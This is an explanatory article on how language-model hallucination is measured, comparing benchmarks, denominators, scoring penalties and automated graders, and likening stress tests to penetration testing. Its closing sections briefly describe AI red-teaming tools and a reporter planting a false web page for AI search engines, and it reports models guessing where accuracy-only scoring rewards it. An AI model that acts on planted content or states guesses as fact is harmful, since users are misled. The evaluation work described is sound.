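A claim counts as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails. The rules are strict. The instructions for legal claims fail a reference if any stated detail, such as the year or page number, is wrong, and fail the content if the source supports only part of it. Admissions of uncertainty don't count as hallucinations. For law, research and medicine, the rate is

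$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted claims that the judge could verify}}$$

A rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of what the model wrote was false, because the rate includes true statements with faulty citations and may leave out false statements with no citation.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per field.

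The hallucination rate for coding uses a different denominator, the number of responses. The judge checks each whole response for nonexistent packages, imports of things a package doesn't contain, and calls that use nonexistent functions or invented arguments. A single error makes the response count as a hallucination, even if the rest of the code is correct. The test uses all 200 coding conversations, which yield 600 responses per model.

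### What HalluHard found

The table gives hallucination rates, in per cent, for some of the models that Fan and colleagues tested. These models all came out between August and December 2025. The average gives each field equal weight, so it mixes three rates measured per claim with one measured per response.

| Model | Average | Coding | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
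| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

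GPT-5.2 Thinking does better than Claude Opus 4.5 without web search but worse with it, by six to eight points in each case. The results without search would therefore mislead a buyer whose product always has it.

Search also helps very unevenly. It cut Opus's rate by more than 50 points in research and medicine. The rate rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law and for Opus in coding, but those increases could easily be chance.

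For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference failed and how often the content failed. A claim can fail in both ways, and usually does when the cited paper doesn't exist. The middle column below shows total failures minus reference failures, which leaves the claims that cite a real paper correctly but attribute something to it that it doesn't support.

| Model, research questions | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | All hallucinated claims |
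|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, almost all of the improvement came from fewer faulty references. Nearly half of its claims still misdescribed a real paper. This is arguably the worse error for readers, because they may look up the paper, find that it exists and not check what it says.

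Opus also halved these errors, but it may have done so partly by citing pages that were easier to read. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. Encyclopaedic sources would suit some users, but might not suit a researcher who needs the original paper.

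In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, they found that 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers (about 20%) reappeared later, compared with 10 of 256 (about 4%) for Claude Opus 4.5.

With so few repeats, copying old references probably explains little of the rise for a model like Opus, although earlier mistakes could mislead it in less obvious ways. The follow-up questions may also be harder. The published instructions for the legal conversations tell the simulated user to be specific and to build on the discussion, so later questions may require finer detail than the first. HalluHard doesn't test the same follow-up questions in fresh conversations, which would help to separate the two explanations.

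In coding conversations, the hallucination rate fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations start with a broad request to build something, then narrow to fixing a function or handling an unusual case. By then much of the relevant code is already in the conversation, so the model has less need to rely on incomplete recall of packages. Long conversations therefore don't always make models hallucinate more, and a company would need to look at what its own users ask for in later turns.

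Models also tended to hallucinate more when coding in more obscure languages. GPT-5 without thinking hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python responses, compared with 47.3% for R, 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. Nearly every model had its lowest rate, or tied for its lowest, in Python, which is consistent with Python being by far the best documented of the four.

Larger and newer models generally did better. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped too, but more reasoning didn't reliably help further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. More reasoning also led to longer answers with more references, which created more chances for error.

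Temperature made almost no difference. Opus averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. Omar and colleagues also found that setting it to zero didn't significantly reduce hallucinations in their clinical cases. In the M-HalDetect experiments, however, the fine-tuned InstructBLIP was noticeably less accurate at the higher temperature, so the effect may depend on the model and the task.

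### Obscure facts and invented ones

A high hallucination rate on HalluHard could mean that models readily make things up, or only that precise, obscure knowledge is hard to get right. Fan and colleagues investigated this in a separate experiment with 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for real but little-known items and for invented ones. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists who had exhibited in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations.

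One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real painting by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, which doesn't exist. Models were more likely to abstain on invented items and to guess on obscure real ones. Bang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in HalluLens, where models could often recognise that a thing didn't exist.

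Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item leaves no trace in a model's training data, whereas an obscure real one leaves enough of a trace for the model to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right. A guess about a real painting also has some chance of being correct. Another, simpler explanation may be that invented titles sound invented. *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* is the sort of title a language model might generate, and another model might treat it as fake for that reason.

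A good score on invented items is weak evidence that a model won't hallucinate about obscure real ones, such as some of the court cases and software packages that lawyers and engineers ask about.

In this experiment, models also abstained far more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. A model can do little with a short question except answer or decline, whereas in a long answer it can get most things right and still include a doubtful detail. The effect of reasoning varied here too. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned first, particularly on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less.

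### Tests that generate new items

A fixed list of questions becomes less useful once it is public. Developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and those who don't may still spend months fixing the particular failures it reveals. Tests that produce new items for each evaluation avoid much of this problem. HalluLens, for example, generates new questions from Wikipedia.

HalluWorld uses artificial settings to test how individual conditions affect hallucination. A program creates each setting and keeps a complete record of what is true there, so the correct answer doesn't depend on a web search or an annotator's knowledge. When researchers change one condition, any change in the error rate must come from that condition or from chance. With ordinary questions, it is hard to tell what causes the errors, because obscure subjects also tend to have less written about them online and more technical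 vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues report results for the hardest part of HalluWorld-Grid, one of the benchmark's environments. This part consists of the 12 combinations of level and text format on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the lowest average rate at 15.5%. With thinking turned on, GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8%. These gaps are small, but there is no sign that the newer models have solved the problem.

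Hallucination rates varied widely between combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without thinking averaged 20.0%, but its rate was 0% on two combinations and 56.1% on another. o3's highest rate was 30.8%. The individual rates are much more informative than the average because they show an engineer which change to a setting makes a model fail. The average also depends on which combinations Liu and colleagues selected, and they selected these because models had failed on them.

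UniHall, also from 2026, searches for ways to vary a test item so that a model fails. This kind of search can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list, and it can adapt as models improve. But the share of failures among the items it finds isn't an ordinary hallucination rate, because a longer or better search would find more failures. If the search runs separately for each model, the models also face different questions, so comparing them is fair only if the searches were equally thorough.

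### Harder tests and ordinary use

Selecting hard items keeps a test informative as models improve, but it weakens the connection to ordinary use. The rate in deployment depends both on how often a model fails under each condition and on how often that condition comes up:

$$H_{\text{use}} = \sum_c p_c\,h_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of real requests that fall under condition $c$, and $h_c$ is the model's hallucination rate on those requests. A stress test estimates $h_c$ for a few difficult conditions, but $p_c$ can only be estimated from real requests.

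Suppose that model A hallucinates on 60% of obscure questions and 2% of ordinary ones, while model B hallucinates on 40% and 4%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. B would do much better on a stress test containing only obscure questions. If obscure questions are 5% of real traffic, however, A has the lower overall rate, at 4.9% against 5.8% for B. If they are 20% of traffic, B has the lower rate, at 11.2% against 13.6%. The rates are equal when about 9% of questions are obscure, so a buyer can't tell from the stress test which model to choose without knowing whether obscure questions make up more or less than 9% of its own traffic.

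A test can stay difficult without using obscure subjects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It covers wrong answers in general, not just hallucination. Its 544 prompts are in groups of four closely related ones, to check whether a model succeeds consistently. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but they averaged only 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires success across the whole group.

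Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four right only about 89% of the time. The stricter measure is still useful because it separates models that score almost the same on single prompts, and because people who rely on a system every day care about consistency. These simple questions are closer to everyday requests than a search for papers with fewer than 30 citations. But they aren't a random sample of use, because Kelly and colleagues chose them partly for how surprising it is when a leading model gets them wrong.

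## How answers are scored and why rates differ

The same set of answers can produce a hallucination rate of 1% or 25%, depending on what the scorer counts and what total that count is divided by. The scoring rule also determines whether guessing can improve a model's score, and automated graders make mistakes too.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a company asks a chatbot 100 questions. The chatbot declines 30, answers 60 correctly and makes at least one mistake in each of the other 10. Its 70 answers contain 5,600 words and 350 factual claims. Twelve of the claims, totaling 48 words, are false. These invented figures give five different hallucination rates, and each kind of rate is used somewhere.

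| Denominator | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 48 / 5,600 | 0.9% |
| Claims | 12 / 350 | 3.4% |
| Questions asked | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Responses that attempt an answer | 10 / 70 | 14.3% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10 / 40 | 25% |

M-HalDetect uses words, leaving interpretation out of the total. HalluHard uses claims for most of its questions, and HalluLens uses attempted answers.

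A rate per claim can look reassuring when the rate per response isn't. If 2% of claims are false and a typical answer contains 20 of them, the share of answers with at least one false claim is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 33\%$$

This assumes errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. For instance, a model may confuse two people with the same name and get everything about one of them wrong. The real share would therefore probably be lower than a third. Someone who has to withdraw a report over a single false statement needs the rate per response, while the rate per claim is useful for estimating the work involved if every claim will be checked anyway.

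Hallucination rates per claim also fall when a model pads its answers with safe statements. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can look more accurate by making fewer and less informative claims. To address this, HalluHard samples a fixed number of claims at random from each answer. This stops a few very long answers from dominating the average, but it doesn't remove the advantage of padding, because if half the claims in an answer are filler, about half the sampled claims will be too.

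### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Many published comparisons of models now rely on AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test made by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on leading models to keep the set difficult, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

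The tested model has no web access and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is graded partially correct, and "28.0" is graded incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

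If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one.

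Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows how much the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, declined 26.6% and got 26.5% wrong. Anthropic treats the 26.5% as the most direct measure of factual hallucination. Artificial Analysis's formula divides wrong answers by wrong answers plus declined questions, which gives 26.5 / (26.5 + 26.6), or about 50%.

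The choice can also reverse a ranking. The system card gives figures for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, on the same test. The last two rows below and Mythos 5's share of correct answers are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Declined | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | 36% | 22% |
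| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 79% |

On the same questions, Mythos 5 gives fewer wrong answers than the other model, and its answers are more likely to be right. But it rarely declines, so when it lacks the right answer it usually gives a wrong one. That matters for a product that can pass declined questions to a search engine or a member of staff. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit such products well.

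Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate can, however, rise when a model improves. Suppose Sonnet 5 learned the answers to half the questions it declined and nothing else changed. It would still get 26.5% of the questions wrong, but the share it didn't answer correctly would fall from 53.1% to 39.8%. Its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 67%, even though it answered more questions correctly and made no new mistakes. The rate is therefore best for comparing models with similar accuracy.

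### The current leaderboard

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 it had already published, then added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower as a result, and the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones, including Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 5.

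The leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard are as follows, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets where it has one.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 67 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 65 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 64 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 78% | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 77% |
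| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), 4% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | LFM3-1.7B, 8% |

The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 at its highest setting got about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer about 21% correctly, and its hallucination rate is the share of those that it got wrong, or roughly 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Fable 5.2 therefore has the best net score but a hallucination rate many times that of the two Gemini models.

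LFM3-1.7B, in third place, is a very small model (1.7 billion parameters, according to its name). It probably answers few of the questions correctly and declines most of the rest. A low hallucination rate alone is not a reason to choose a model, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

News reports often omit what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the 4.2% is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly. Voss also indicates that Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions. Reading the rate as a share of all questions would exaggerate Fable 5.2's errors much more, turning an error rate of about 12% into one of about 57%.

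Two organisations can report different rates for the same model even when they use the same formula. The June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev) quotes Artificial Analysis's rate for Claude Opus 4.8 as 36%. Anthropic's figures for the same model, 21.2% wrong and a net score of 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, imply a rate of about 51%. Different reasoning settings or a different grading model could explain the gap. A buyer should compare rates only when one organisation has measured them all in the same way.

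### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy alone, which gives a model no credit for answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarises a paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that this is one reason hallucinations persist.

The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, with no labels to mark which statements are true. Spelling and brackets follow regular patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. But a person's birthday doesn't follow from any pattern, and if it rarely appears in the training text, the model has little basis for predicting it. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

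Later training could teach a model to abstain in such cases, but tests that score only accuracy discourage abstaining. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The best models with web search answer nearly all of them correctly, but these two answered far fewer correctly.

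| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini wins by two points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model that thinks its answer has probability $t$ of being right can expect to score

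$$t - \lambda(1 - t)$$

by answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$t > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

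A small penalty for wrong answers would reverse the SimpleQA ranking. If each wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores $22 - 26\lambda$ and o4-mini scores $24 - 75\lambda$, so GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. With a penalty of 1, the scores are −4 and −51.

Anthropic's models show the same trade-off. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, down from about 49% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, so it looks worse on accuracy alone. But its share of wrong answers also fell, from 35.0% to 26.5%. Anthropic cautions that problems in the second half of Sonnet 5's training may have affected these results. Anthropic also found that the later Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score.

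### Objections to the argument

It isn't obvious that changing benchmarks would change how models behave, because benchmarks don't train models. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they influence developers, who want their models to do well on leaderboards. This is plausible, but the SimpleQA table is weak evidence for it, because it shows that two models behave differently without showing why. OpenAI also released the more cautious model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy. Other pressures, such as users' preference for confident answers, could encourage guessing under any scoring rule.

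A penalty discourages only the errors that a model has some reason to suspect, so its effect depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, a property known as calibration. A model that is 95% sure of a common misconception will state it even when the penalty is 9. OpenAI argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can always abstain when it is uncertain, and that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. In its example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge how confident it is in its answer.

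Penalties can also make an unhelpful model look good. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have had a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they first tested. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. With the top scores now above 60, constant refusal would no longer rank near the top, but on a harder test it could again. Publishing accuracy beside the net score makes this easy to spot. The right size for the penalty still depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, so a penalty of 1 may be about right for trivia but far too low for questions about drug doses.

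It is also unclear whether the main scoreboards need to change, since specialised hallucination tests already exist. OpenAI replies that a few such tests have little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly moved towards OpenAI's position by including hallucination in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall score. The index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) 5%. HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, has a weight of 10%. Models have to state their confidence in each HLE-Diamond answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

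Combining the measures in this way can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. For example, a model that gets 79% right, gets 12% wrong and declines 9%, which is roughly Fable 5.2's record, receives 10.04 index points from the two AA-Omniscience components together. If it then correctly answers one of every nine questions it used to decline, those points fall to 10.00, because the smaller denominator raises its hallucination rate. The loss is tiny, but a correct answer should never lower a score. The net score avoids the problem because its denominator is always the full set of questions.

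AA-Omniscience also tells models that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, which few users do. A model that follows this instruction in the test might guess much more often in ordinary conversation, so its measured hallucination rate could understate the rate in a product whose instructions don't mention abstaining.

### How automated graders check long answers

A short answer is fairly easy to grade because a grading model only has to compare it with a reference answer. A long answer has no single reference, so most automated graders check it claim by claim. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris, and she won two Nobel Prizes" contains a false claim about her birthplace and a true claim about her prizes, and a grader would check each separately.

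1. An extraction model splits the sentence into atomic claims, here "Marie Curie was born in Paris" and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes". It has to replace "she" with the name, because the grader will check each claim separately.
2. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the results and may search again.
3. A model compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. The claim about the prizes passes, while the one about Paris fails because Curie was born in Warsaw.

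An error at any step can change the rate. If the extraction model skips the claim about Paris, the mistake isn't counted. If it writes "She was born in Paris", the search may return pages about someone else.

The best-known grader of this kind is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), released with the LongFact benchmark in 2024. Fan and colleagues explain that SAFE makes five searches per claim but uses only snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each link. This works well for facts that an encyclopaedia states in one sentence, but less well when the evidence is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long paper. SAFE may then reject a true claim because no snippet contains the relevant passage, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it.

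HalluHard's judge opens the sources themselves and stops searching once it has enough evidence. To compare the two approaches, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to check just over 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions, which took about 10 hours. They then measured how often each automated judge agreed with the students' consensus on whether the cited reference was correct and on whether it supported the claim.

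| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three graders did well on references, since checking whether a paper exists is usually easy. Content was harder to grade, and HalluHard's judge did six points better on it than SAFE. The judge also cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with web search.

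Six points is only about seven of the 120 claims, though. With so few claims, each content figure has a margin of error of roughly six or seven points, and probably more because the claims come from just 10 answers. Reading the full source should help, for the reasons Fan and colleagues give, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much. It also covered only research questions, so it provides little evidence of how well the judge handles law or medicine.

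The automatic graders can agree with the consensus more often than the students agree with each other. Two students may disagree because one made a mistake, and the consensus should contain fewer mistakes. That may be why all three graders appear to do better than the students on references.

High agreement can also be misleading when errors are very common or very rare. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 84% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions without web search, so a judge that labelled every claim as hallucinated would be right 84% of the time. It is more informative to report two separate figures, the share of false claims that the judge catches and the share of true claims that it wrongly flags.

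### Judge errors at low hallucination rates

A judge's false alarms inflate the measured hallucination rate most when a model makes few mistakes. Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims and 1% of them are false. A judge catches all 100 false claims but also flags 5% of the 9,900 true ones, which adds 495 false alarms. The measured hallucination rate is 595 / 10,000, or almost 6%, and 83% of the flags are false alarms.

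More generally, if $e$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of false claims that the judge catches and $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,e + f\,(1 - e)$$

The table shows the result for a judge that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
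| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 60% | 56% | 4% |

This judge overstates hallucination rates below about 33% and understates higher ones. The distortion is modest at the high rates typical of HalluHard, but when the true rate is 1%, the measured rate mostly reflects the judge's mistakes.

Progress also becomes hard to see. If a developer halves a model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%. The judge will still rank two models correctly if it makes the same kinds of error on both, but it may not if, say, one model cites web pages that the judge can open and the other cites papers behind a paywall. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of one model's true claims and 7% of the other's, the second model could have half the first model's true rate and still look worse.

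A measured rate limits how common false alarms can be. OpenAI measured rates of around 1% for GPT-5 Thinking on LongFact, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of true claims there. But false alarms could still account for most of the measured rate, and the number of errors the grader missed can't be calculated from the formula.

If $s$ and $f$ are known, rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate:

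$$e = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

The false-alarm rate $f$ is hard to measure precisely enough for this correction. With a measured rate of 6% and a judge that catches 90% of errors, the corrected rate is 2.3% if $f$ is 4%, 1.2% if $f$ is 5%, and zero if $f$ is 6%. To estimate a false-alarm rate near 5% to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 7,300 true claims. At the students' pace of 12 an hour, that would take one person more than 600 hours.

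A cheaper approach is to have a second model review each flag. Artificial Analysis does this in Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which AI agents draft legal documents from a set of case files. One judge lists statements that seem to contradict the files or have no basis in them. A second judge, which Artificial Analysis calls a skeptic, then upholds each flag, dismisses it or merges it with another. In the example above, the 90% judge produces 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms. If a second judge upheld 90% of the correct flags and dismissed 80% of the false alarms, 81 correct flags and 99 false alarms would remain. The measured rate would drop from 5.9% to 1.8%, much closer to the true 1%, although more than half the remaining flags would still be wrong.

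The second judge's review is especially important in Harvey LAB-AA because a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. If the first judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of true claims, a flawless document with 100 claims would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. But the second judge also dismisses some real errors. The hallucination check only compares documents with the case files and doesn't verify citations to case law or statutes, so a memo that cites an invented court case could still pass.

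## The comparison with penetration testing

A hallucination stress test is similar to a penetration test, in which security specialists attack a company's computer systems with its permission and report the weaknesses they find. Some makers of AI testing tools already treat hallucination as a weakness to probe for. A stress test is useful for finding errors and checking fixes, but it is a poor guide to how often users will see errors, because that depends on what they ask.

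### How a penetration test works

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

During planning, the testers and the system's owner agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, what methods they may use and what they must leave alone. This agreement, often called the rules of engagement, authorises actions that the organisation's policies would normally forbid, such as breaking into its machines. During discovery, the testers collect information about the target, including which programs and versions it runs, and check this information against databases of known vulnerabilities.

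The testers then attack the system. One common weakness is a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. To check for it, a tester enters a database command where the form expects a name. If the database runs the command, the tester has confirmed the flaw and can see what an intruder could read or change. This confirmation distinguishes a penetration test from an automated vulnerability scan, which only reports possible flaws and often raises false alarms.

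The final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and explains how to fix it, but it doesn't estimate how many break-ins to expect next year. Scarfone and colleagues recommend trying both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones. They also describe any security assessment as a snapshot, since systems change afterwards.

### Hallucination in security tools

AI companies usually call this kind of work red teaming, a term that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. In computer security, red teaming differs from penetration testing. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, describe red teaming as modelling an adversary and mapping the weaknesses it could use, and penetration testing as experts actively trying to find weaknesses in a system. The term "red teaming" is much looser in AI, where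 Feffer and colleagues found little agreement on what it covers.

Promptfoo, a tool for red teaming language models, has a hallucination plugin that a developer enables in the same configuration as its other red-team tests. According to Promptfoo's *Hallucination Plugin* page, the plugin generates reasonable-sounding requests for something unlikely, unverifiable or false. One example is a request to a travel agent chatbot for the top five authentic Namibian restaurants in Savannah, Georgia. Another is a request for the daily routine of Julius Caesar's personal chef.

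Giskard's *Hallucination & Misinformation* page lists similar tests, which the company calls probes, under the misinformation entry in the top ten risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Some of these probes are hardly attacks. One generates simple factual questions from the customer's own documents and checks whether the system answers them correctly, which is closer to an ordinary exam than to a penetration test. The questions still come from a program, though, and not from customers.

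*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from the Microsoft red team's tests of more than 100 AI products. One is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that its builders already understand, whereas a red team can investigate harms that nobody has defined yet. For example, Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish.

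By that standard, most hallucination stress tests are benchmarks, even when their questions look like attacks. HalluHard, for example, tests for unsupported citations and invented code packages, which were chosen as targets before any questions were written. UniHall is closer to red teaming because it searches for new ways to make a model fail.

### Where the comparison holds

Both kinds of tester save time by starting with known weak spots. A penetration tester checks for outdated software and default passwords, and a hallucination tester asks the model about obscure papers and things that don't exist. If a chatbot invents a clause in a company's refund policy, the company would rather learn about it from a tester than from a customer.

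A single failure is enough for this purpose. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes one common use of AI red teaming as an "existence proof", meaning an example that shows a bad behaviour is possible without measuring how often it occurs. An engineer who sees the invented refund clause can immediately start looking for the cause, which might be an out-of-date document, a failed search or an instruction that discourages "I don't know" answers.

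Experience in security also supports testing the finished product. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testing only a model may miss weaknesses in the production system built around it. The same should apply to hallucination. A customer-service chatbot might fetch the wrong version of a policy and summarise it faithfully, an error that no test of the model alone would find. Such a test could also overstate the problem if the product filters out invented answers.

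The comparison also holds for retesting, with some changes. Scarfone and colleagues advise that a test team can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. A team can easily do this with a fixed list of questions but not with HalluHard's full conversations, because the simulated user's follow-up questions depend on the model's answers. Passing a single retest may also be weak evidence of a fix, since a model that gives a particular wrong answer one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing without any fix. The team would need 29 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of passing by luck below 5%.

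Repeating the old questions also can't show whether the model has improved or only learned those questions. A sensible retest would repeat the original questions many times to check the fix, and add new ones of the same type to see how far it extends.

### Errors without an attacker

In security, a rare weakness can be as serious as a common one because attackers look for it. If only one input in a billion opens a database to strangers, a competent attacker who knows that input will use it every time. Chatbot users are usually trying to get a correct answer and run into hallucinations by accident, so it matters a great deal how often people ask the question that triggers one. A false answer that only one question in a billion provokes will do little harm overall, unless the harm in each case is extreme.

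Sometimes, though, an attacker causes the error. The reporter Thomas Germain made up a hot-dog-eating championship and planted a false page about it for AI search engines to find. Someone could do the same to promote a fake medicine. The comparison with penetration testing fits such cases well, since the attacker chooses the subject and can keep trying until something works.

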